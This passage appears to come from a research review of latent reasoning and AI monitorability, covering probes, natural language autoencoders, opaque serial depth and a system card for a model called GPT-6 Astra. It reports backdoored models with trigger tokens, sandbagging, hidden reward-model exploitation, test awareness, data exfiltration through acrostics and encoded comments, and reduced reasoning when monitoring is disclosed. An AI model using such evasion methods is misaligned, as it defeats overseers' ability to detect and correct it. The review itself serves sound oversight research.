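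Decoding can also find apparent reasoning in a model that lacks the supposed mechanism. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with Coconut's curriculum but gave it a fixed set of learned placeholder vectors instead of feeding its own hidden states back to it. The logit lens recovered more intermediate results from this model than from CODI. The control also reproduced the pattern on ProsQA that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search through several paths. The hidden states at the placeholder positions can still contain real calculations, so the decoded numbers may be genuine, but they aren't evidence that feeding vectors back produced them.

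*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes latent vectors as faithful, compressed versions of written steps. Even if that is right, a vector may contain more than the words nearest to it. Shen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to write out the kind of numbers that CODI's thoughts decode to. It solved 34.0% of GSM8K, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with CODI's 43.7%. CODI may have learned more from its teacher than the decoded numbers convey, although the two models were also trained differently.

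All these methods look better on arithmetic than they would on other tasks. A researcher knows that 30 and 40 should appear on the way to 70, and can predict that 17 should become 18 when one number changes. If a model is deciding which of two job applicants to recommend, nobody knows the correct intermediate values or can predict how changing a line in one application should change the next vector. A decoder might return "experience" or "risk", which would sound plausible whatever the model was doing.

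Building a decoder into the model may make latent thoughts easier to read. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a dedicated decoder to turn them into a full written solution. The decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more often than for any comparison model. The researchers also made pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value. The decoded text usually showed the new value, and the final answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the other models. This test checks both whether the thoughts can be read and whether they agree with the answer, but it still relies on questions with known intermediate values.

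### The missing test after reinforcement learning

Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may come from training on written solutions, and that the logit lens may fail on models less closely tied to language. Reinforcement learning could weaken that connection.

Only a few studies test latent steps after training with rewards. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) did so with a model whose latent steps are discrete symbols instead of free vectors. Forcing the model to stop after four steps lowered its average accuracy of 63.2% by 12.4 points, so it depended on the later steps. The experiment was run only after reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether the rewards changed that dependence.

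Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, taught Qwen3 14B to play chess with continuous thoughts, then applied GRPO with a reward that penalised illegal moves and false claims of checkmate. The share of legal moves rose from 48% before GRPO to 61% after it, and false claims of checkmate disappeared, but the model did not get better at finding the best move.

Replacing the thoughts with random noise, or with one fixed vector for every board, made no difference either before or after reinforcement learning. Removing them hurt performance slightly. Setting them to zero reduced the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. This doesn't show that the thoughts were essential, because the model played normally with the fixed vector, which also contains no information about the board. The zeros probably did damage because they were unlike any input the model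 had been given before. Kshirsagar concludes that the rewards improved the model's weights and made the model more robust to disruption, without making it use its thoughts more. Since the model didn't use the content of its thoughts even before reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show how rewards affect a model that does.

Yang and colleagues also measured, before and after reinforcement learning, how likely one model was to produce the marker that switches it into latent mode. At places where the training text switched, the probability fell from 0.85 to 0.48. At random places it stayed below 0.01, so the model had become more selective about when to use latent reasoning. Their interventions indicate that the latent steps contribute to the answer, mainly through the first hidden state that the model feeds back. The switching probabilities do not measure whether the latent vectors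 became easier or harder to read.

No study appears to have decoded a model's continuous thoughts across many problems both before and after rewarding answers that depend on them. The closest is Ren's work on the looped model Huginn, which shows the decoded loops for a single problem. The experiment would not be hard to run, because You et al. applied rewards to Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the same combinations that Dilgren and Wiegreffe learned to decode, and both teams used GSM8K. Running the medal test on those models before and after the rewards would show whether the decoded steps still respond as they should, and swapping the vectors would show whether the answers still depend on them.

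## Experiments on monitoring models that reason in latent states

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can score a single property, such as whether the model relied on a hint. This lets an overseer look for one behaviour without decoding all of the model's reasoning. Several experiments from 2026 test whether tools like this can replace readable reasoning.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

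*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answers immediately, one writes out its reasoning, and two latent versions, CODI and SIM-CoT, use six continuous thoughts. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI with an added decoder that learns to rebuild each written step from the matching thought.

Each question included a remark in which the user guessed the answer. The model counted as relying on this hint if it gave the hinted answer with the remark and a different answer without it. A monitor saw only the run with the hint. The hints were always correct, because reliance on a wrong hint would be obvious from the answer alone. A model rarely arrives at a randomly chosen wrong answer by itself.

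The original latent models did not follow such hints in mathematics. A correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models to exploit hints, and during training they saved copies that relied on the hints to different degrees. By the end of training, CODI solved 94.5% of the problems when given a hint and 54.4% without one.

The three monitors used different inputs. For the model that writes out its reasoning, Qwen3 14B read that reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. A second language model, trained on labelled examples, read the question and any text the monitored model produced. The latent models produced only the answer as text, but the researchers could also give this monitor words decoded from the latent thoughts with the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. The third monitor was a probe that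 read the hidden states at the answer.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case of reliance above a random case without reliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The monitors were trained on problems like those in GSM8K and ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. SVAMP and SIQA test them on unfamiliar math and commonsense questions. The GSM8K and ECQA figures were calculated by subtracting the reported changes, so rounding may shift them by 0.01.

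| Model and monitor | GSM8K | SVAMP (unfamiliar) | ECQA | SIQA (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning: trained text monitor | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning: Qwen3 14B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning: trained text monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
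| CODI: text monitor, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: text monitor with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: text monitor, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT: text monitor with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: text monitor with decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

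Written reasoning helped the monitors in mathematics because reliance on a hint often left a visible contradiction. In one chain, the model calculated 90/7.5=12 and then answered 13. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On ECQA, the reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26% of cases with reliance and 7% of the others. A model can write plausible support for almost any answer to a commonsense question, so a monitor has less to find. When the researchers paired hint-reliant answers with reasoning from other questions to force a mismatch, the text monitor's AUROC on ECQA rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

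Words decoded from the thoughts followed the same pattern. In mathematics, the logit lens recovered numbers from the calculation, and with them the text monitor scored almost as well as it did on written reasoning. On ECQA, the decoded words were useless. For example, when SIM-CoT correctly answered that the US keeps its gold reserve at Fort Knox, its decoder returned "People tend to go to a vacation in a house".

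Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. The results for familiar questions support this. On unfamiliar commonsense questions, though, probe scores fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, compared with about 0.05 for the other two models, and SIM-CoT's probe was then close to guessing. Overseers should give this result considerable weight because deployed models constantly receive unfamiliar inputs.

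### Reliance or difficulty

Because the hint is always correct, a model relies on it under this definition exactly when it gives the hinted answer and would have failed without the hint. Anyone can see whether the answer matches the hint, so the monitor only has to judge whether the problem was too hard for the model to solve alone. It can partly infer this from the question itself.

The text monitor for the model that never reasons saw only the question and the answer, yet it scored 0.87 on GSM8K. The high scores for latent models may therefore partly reflect good estimates of difficulty, so they don't establish that the monitors detected how the model used the hint.

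The probe also read the hidden states at the answer, after the latent reasoning had finished. When the researchers limited the monitors to only the reasoning, probes did better than decoded words on the latent models' mathematics, while reading the text usually worked better for written reasoning. Scores on ECQA were generally lower, possibly because the models hardly use their reasoning on such questions, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on logic puzzles.

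A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour, which this study took from about 1,500 mathematics problems. Someone who reads a written chain of thought can notice misconduct that nobody thought to label. The study covers only one small model, one kind of hint and a behaviour that the researchers deliberately trained. It is therefore better evidence that latent reasoning can leave detectable signals than that probes can replace reading a chain of thought.

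### Planted misaligned reasoning

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested a behaviour closer to what worries overseers, using GPT-2 trained with the Coconut procedure on 10,000 social situations. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote one chain of moral reasoning and one that considered deception or harm.

Ramjee used two trigger tokens to control the model. The arming trigger alone produced immoral reasoning but a moral action. Adding the release trigger, which did nothing by itself, made the action immoral too. After training had replaced the written reasoning with continuous thoughts, the model chose a moral action 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 91.7% with the arming trigger and 12.4% with both. Without the release trigger, its actions therefore gave almost no sign of whether it was armed.

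Ramjee trained probes to distinguish thoughts produced with both triggers from thoughts produced with only the release trigger, then tested whether they could distinguish the armed model from the model with no trigger, although both usually acted morally. At the first continuous thought, the probes were 89.4% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.95. Accuracy fell at every step, to 58.3% at the sixth (guessing would give 50%). Ramjee interprets this as harmful planning that the model later suppresses, and recommends monitoring the early thoughts.

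The probes may have detected only traces of the arming trigger in the hidden states. The trigger was present in every armed case and absent from every comparison case, so these traces would be enough to tell the cases apart. They could also fade over six steps. A control with a meaningless trigger that changes neither the reasoning nor the action would help separate the two explanations. Ramjee also acknowledges that planted behaviour in a model with 124 million parameters may differ from misalignment that arises naturally in a larger one.

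### Describing hidden states in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which instead produce open-ended descriptions of hidden states. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one hidden state in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor estimates the hidden state from those passages alone.

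If h is the original state and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the verbaliser's basic reward is

−‖h − ĥ‖²

A description receives a higher reward when it helps the reconstructor get closer to the original hidden state. The verbaliser learns through a policy gradient method such as GRPO, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The weights of the model under study never change, so the reinforcement learning improves descriptions of hidden states rather than changing the states themselves.

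Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training the verbaliser to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. A KL penalty then kept the descriptions close to that style. Without these steps, the two models could in principle develop a private code, since the reward didn't depend on readability. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

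Reconstruction quality is the share of the variation between hidden states that the rebuilt states capture. Always guessing the average state scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The early training on summaries produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became more useful on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

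### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

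In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method that traces how internal features influence an output supported this account.

The NLA also detected signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when its responses didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the NLA's descriptions mentioned being tested. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the share of responses flagged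 or left it unchanged.

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model while hiding that motive. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify the motive without seeing the training data. Agents with earlier tools had not done this reliably. But when an NLA read a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth in the other tests, its descriptions covered only some of the resulting habits and never mentioned reward models. Whether an auditor finds the cause can therefore depend on which layer the NLA reads.

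*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) were later used in audits of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also tests whether NLAs add information that a model can't report itself. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3 8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, age group or historical period from NLA descriptions of a few hidden states than from the text itself.

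### Convincing descriptions can be wrong

NLAs often make false claims. Given a text about Korean history, one NLA named a historical source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs are more reliable on broad themes than on specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. These findings come from claims about the input text, which an auditor can check against the text itself. Auditors have no similar record for checking claims about what the model believes or intends.

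In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a hidden state, not that it explains what the state does. They apply this to the evidence on test awareness, arguing that a state that represents artificial-looking prompts would respond to more realistic wording in the same way as a belief about being tested.

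Editing a description and observing how the model's behaviour changes provides stronger evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's hidden state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that affects the output, though the edited vector may simply have introduced the idea of a mouse.

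More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more truthful. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the rate grew with standard training on open models. They propose a different reward that limits the growth. Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This improved accuracy when used briefly at the end of training, but longer use made the descriptions vague.

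NLAs were also weak at the task in Ferreira and colleagues' study. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading mark beside one option caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after 100 of 500 training rounds, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Ferreira and colleagues' probes scored much better, but the probes had labelled examples and could use the difficulty of the question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared NLAs with a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. Monitors generally did better with the NLA's descriptions, but not at detecting that a model had followed a hint.

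### NLAs and latent reasoning

No published study appears to have tried an NLA on Coconut, CODI or a looped model. iter.ca tried to explain CODI's thoughts with a question-answering model, which is a different method.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary models that answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge whether the verbaliser's description of the hidden state just before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as a particular formula. Scores rose early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Mentioning a plausible technique is also weak evidence that the model used it, because a verbaliser that recovers the problem from the hidden state could guess how someone might solve it.

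The method would also be harder to apply to continuous thoughts, because the verbaliser first learns from summaries of the preceding text, and a continuous thought may contain steps that appear in no text. With CODI, researchers could instead use the written solutions from its training. The verbaliser would then tend to describe reasoning that resembles those solutions, and its descriptions could be wrong if later rewards had changed how the model reasons.

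Longer reasoning takes more compute to monitor, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state. It would write about 3,000 tokens for CODI's six thoughts, and more than 800,000 for the 1,649 steps that the larger *Latent-GRPO* model takes on an average hard problem.

### When training moves the hidden states

A monitor that works today may stop working after the model's next round of training. Suppose deceptive states lie near (1,0) and honest ones near (0,0), so a probe that flags any state whose first coordinate is above 0.5 separates them perfectly. Training on an outcome reward alone could move the deceptive states to (0,1), where this probe would miss all of them but a new probe could still find them. It could also move them to (0,0), where no probe on these coordinates could tell them apart from honest states.

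There is little evidence on how often this happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs seem to transfer well between differently trained versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) examined models that had learned to conceal a secret word. An NLA recovered the word in most cases by describing the difference between each model's hidden states and those of the original model. Learning to hide one word probably changes a model much less than learning a new way to reason.

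Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tested how well probes work before and after reinforcement learning. The paper is a Stanford course project, and most of its experiments use a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model combined a few given numbers to reach a target, writing out its reasoning, and a probe at the end of the reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct. After 100 updates with an ordinary outcome reward, the AUROC of newly fitted probes had risen from 0.90 to 0.98. Probes transferred between the earlier and later models still scored at least 0.95. So a probe can keep working after some reinforcement learning, at least when the run is short, the reasoning is written and the probe measures the same thing as the reward.

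### Rewarding the probe's score

When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the same probe's score as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points for the model already trained on correct answers and by 22 for the earlier model. The model had learned to produce stylistic features that usually accompanied correct answers. Özeren and Assenmacher's value head also failed, but accuracy stayed about the same.

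Using the probe only to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Training remained stable when the researchers multiplied the probe's score by the ordinary reward for a correct answer, which kept the reward for wrong answers low whatever the probe's score. The resulting small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction affected the model's behaviour. Before they rewarded the probe, adding a vector in that direction changed accuracy no more than adding a random vector. Afterwards, adding the probe's vector gave accuracy eight points higher than adding a random one. A different direction that also predicted correctness, but that they had not rewarded, still had no clear effect. They conclude that the reward gave the probe's direction some influence over the answers. However, the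 first test used only 97 partial solutions, so few that an eight-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the result needs a larger replication.

More generally, Ferreira and colleagues warn that training against monitors of internal states can weaken them. This matters for developers that already use such monitors, including OpenAI, whose activation probes the next section covers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a more hopeful approach, training the model itself so that others can decode its hidden states and check individual claims about them. Even if this works, the model would have to stay decodable through later training that rewards something else.

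### A test of monitoring under latent reinforcement learning

Ferreira and colleagues name reinforcement learning as an open question for monitoring latent states. A convincing test would fit the probes before latent reinforcement learning begins, leave them unchanged afterward, and exclude their scores from the reward. Researchers could, for example, start with CODI and apply the method of You and colleagues.

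The researchers would test the probes at intervals during training and again at the end, on behaviours that the probes had not been trained to detect. For example, a probe trained on reliance on users' hints might be tested on reliance on a leaked answer key or a planted shortcut. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint would show whether an earlier probe failed because the information had moved or because it had become harder for any probe to find. A monitor given only the question and answer would show how much could be detected without the hidden states. Comparison with a model rewarded for written reasoning would show whether any decline in detection was specific to latent reasoning.

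The test should also keep the alarm threshold fixed, because AUROC depends only on how cases rank. If training lowered every score by 0.3, the AUROC would stay the same, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss a case whose score fell from 0.7 to 0.4.

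## Measurements and disclosures from deployed models

The experiments described so far used small open models whose internals researchers could examine. Companies publish much less about the models most people use, so outsiders usually rely on calculations of how much unreadable computation a design permits and tests of what the finished model can do when it writes no reasoning. Both came up in a public argument in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month as its most capable model.

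### How to count opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through something people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable parts are the tokens. Only steps that must run one after another add to the depth. A thousand independent multiplications count as one step, because enough processors could do them all at once.

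Addition takes more steps because each operation can combine only two numbers. To add four numbers, a computer adds two pairs at the same time and then adds the subtotals, which takes two steps. The number of steps for n numbers is log₂ n, rounded up, so adding a thousand numbers takes ten steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps). The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

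Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit, within a size limit, that computes the same function. Without the limit, a giant table with the right output for every possible input could count as a shallow circuit. Nobody can search through all the possible circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds that come from counting the steps in a network's actual design.

For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the bound is

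11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the greatest length the model supports, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. The bound for the 1B version is 4,490, so a model with 27 times as many parameters is only 2.6 times as deep. The figures also depend somewhat on how people calculate them. An automatic calculator gave results 27% to 29% higher than hand calculations for the same Gemma models.

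A looped model multiplies the depth of its looped layers by the number of loops, but it still produces a readable token at the end. Continuous thoughts can raise the depth much further, because each one adds a whole pass through the model. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned in six unreadable continuous thoughts, the longest chain would span about seven passes, or roughly 31,000 steps.

### When the steps in between are readable

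If people could read those six thoughts, the same model would have a depth of one pass. It is hard to judge whether they can, because the logit lens recovered Carmen's 30, 40 and 70 from a Coconut model but recovers much less on other tasks.

The bound for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, depends heavily on whether its drafts count as readable. The model drafts many tokens at once and revises the draft over a series of steps. If the drafts count as readable, the longest unreadable chain is a single revision, and the bound is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. That difference is smaller than the gap between the two ways of calculating the bound for Gemma 3. If the drafts don't count, the revisions form one long chain, and at the maximum number of steps the bound is roughly 48 times larger.

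Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests of a model's intermediate text. The first is whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that text alone. The second is whether the model learned to produce the text by imitating people, and how much of its later training had some other purpose. A diffusion model's drafts do well on the second test, but a readable draft of an answer may not contain the reasoning behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a diffusion model may explain its reasoning less well than an ordinary model of similar depth.

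### Redwood's rule for readable text

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to leave less room for judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, posted a first version in September and a fuller one in November. They treat an output as readable if it meets four conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
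- The possible outputs are still the tokens the model learned at that stage.
- Nobody has since modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded hidden states.
- Training has not sent derivatives back through the output as if it were a continuous vector.

Coconut fails the test because its continuous thoughts aren't tokens. Soft tokens fail for the same reason, even when each mixture is close to a single word. Written descriptions from a natural language autoencoder fail once training has strongly optimised them to encode hidden states. Ordinary written reasoning passes no matter how much reinforcement learning is applied.

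The table applies these conditions to designs from earlier sections.

| Design | What counts as unreadable | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Hidden states | One pass |
| Model with a steering vector | Hidden states | One pass |
| Ouro 2.6B, four loops | Hidden states in all loops | One pass of 192 layers instead of 48 |
| Coconut, six continuous thoughts | Hidden states and continuous thoughts | About seven passes |
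| HRPO | Hidden states and the mixture added to each word | Grows by one pass with every word |
| *Latent-GRPO*, 7B model | Hidden states and mixtures of words | About 1,650 passes on an average hard problem |

The measure does not distinguish between small and large amounts of information that bypass the words a model writes. HRPO's place in the table may therefore seem harsh, since an overseer can still read a word at every step.

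The depth measure has the opposite problem with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model's written reasoning drifted into mixed languages, and a strong penalty on length could make such text even harder to follow, but neither changes the depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because people can calculate the depth before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. They recommend the measure as a complement to direct tests of monitorability.

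The bound limits how many steps a model could take in sequence, but a better-trained model of the same depth may use those steps far more effectively. The bound also does not reflect skills a model learned from other models. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a deep model could develop a skill such as hiding messages in its text, and that a shallower model could then learn it by imitating the deep model's outputs. They suggest that companies disclose when they train on the outputs of deep models.

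For ordinary open models, the measure has grown slowly in recent years. It closely tracks the number of layers, so counting layers would work nearly as well for most of these models. The more elaborate definition is useful for designs such as Coconut and HRPO, where the number of layers is a poor guide to how long the model can compute without writing text.

### Tests without written reasoning

A direct test is to make a model answer immediately and measure how hard a problem it can solve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with mathematics competition problems. It estimates how long each problem takes a person and reports the model's time horizon, which is the human solving time at which the model gets half the problems right.

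A test of a model's internal reasoning must leave it nowhere else to reason, because a model that can write a long answer or use a programming tool can put its working there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore separates out tasks that demand an immediate number, and reports that Astra improved on those too. It also reports AISI's results, in which Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

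AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high because of contamination, meaning that the model may have seen some of the problems during training. A 31-minute horizon also doesn't mean that the model does 31 minutes of human thinking in one pass, because a person works through a problem mostly one step at a time, whereas a transformer does much of its work in parallel. Finally, the horizon is for competition mathematics. Planning a sabotage over many actions may take a different mix of memory, calculation and foresight, so success at one is only a rough guide to success at the other.

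In September, OpenAI had no plans to let customers turn reasoning off completely. But Astra sometimes writes little or no reasoning even when it could write a lot, so its ability to work without written reasoning also matters in ordinary use.

### The report about Astra's architecture

In September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which would make it a looped model. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI published a blog post the same day promising "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for the new model. The report alarmed some safety researchers because loops add computation that nobody can read. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 joint paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which asked developers to report this kind of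 change.

Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues cite the reply as a sign that the industry already informally uses the idea of opaque serial depth.

The reply is compatible with the report. If GPT-4 had, for illustration, 100 layers, a model within a factor of two would have between 50 and 200, and a looped model could reach 200 by running 50 stored layers four times. Two current models could also differ by a factor of four, one at 50 and the other at 200, so the reply does not establish how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor.

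If Pachocki was counting the longest unreadable path, his figure does rule out some more worrying designs. A model that passed continuous thoughts from step to step through a long problem would be hundreds or thousands of times as deep as GPT-4. If Astra loops at all, it is much more like Ouro, which makes a few passes before each word, than like Coconut.

### What the system card found

In the card, published on September 3, OpenAI described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In the main tests, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, a question about Astra's behaviour. In some tests, the question is whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions, or everything together. The score combines how often the monitor catches the behaviour with how often it correctly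 clears runs without that behaviour.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out evidence the monitors needed. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought contained a reason that looked independent of the opinion.

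Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test this was because Astra's methods were easier to spot. Both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Sol tended to use subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

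OpenAI also measured chain-of-thought control, or how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. A low score is better because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Each test pairs a benchmark question with an instruction, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. Longer chains are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

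In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the models to think about something other than the question. Sol complained briefly about the instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a desk and a mug near the window, and still answered correctly. A model can recall a fact without any reasoning, so the description probably wasn't hiding any. On a physics problem, Astra wrote out a real calculation in alternating capital and lowercase letters. This is more impressive, but the calculation was still readable.

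| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Chain-of-thought control, 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chain-of-thought control (AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor caught, after instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

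The fourth row comes from a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told the models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also sees the answers, caught almost none of the sandbagging from either model. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether the model doesn't know the answer or is pretending not to. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

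In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to break into a planted decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when Astra had not been told about monitoring. When Astra was told in a message that such a monitor was in use, but was not asked to evade it, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught considerably fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning at all, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught all of them.

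OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output, and asked it to work on them secretly during a programming job. Astra solved some, but a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't yet hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The greater danger is misconduct that is easy enough for Astra to carry out without writing anything down, and the longer time horizon suggests that more misconduct is now that easy.

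OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that Astra misbehaves less. The last row of the table supports this, showing 53% fewer serious flags. A monitor produced the flags, so some of the drop could reflect misconduct that it missed. This seems unlikely to explain most of the drop, because serious cases such as deleting data or disabling safeguards are visible in the model's actions. The monitor is more likely to have missed subtle misconduct.

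### AISI's wider trend

In May 2026, AISI warned that developers and governments might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is a shorter account of the same work.

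凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports higher figures for Astra. According to the article, AISI now estimates that Astra can solve, without writing any working, problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best model AISI had tested earlier, the figure was about six minutes. The ratio is slightly smaller than the one in the system card, but both sets of figures put Astra far ahead of earlier models.

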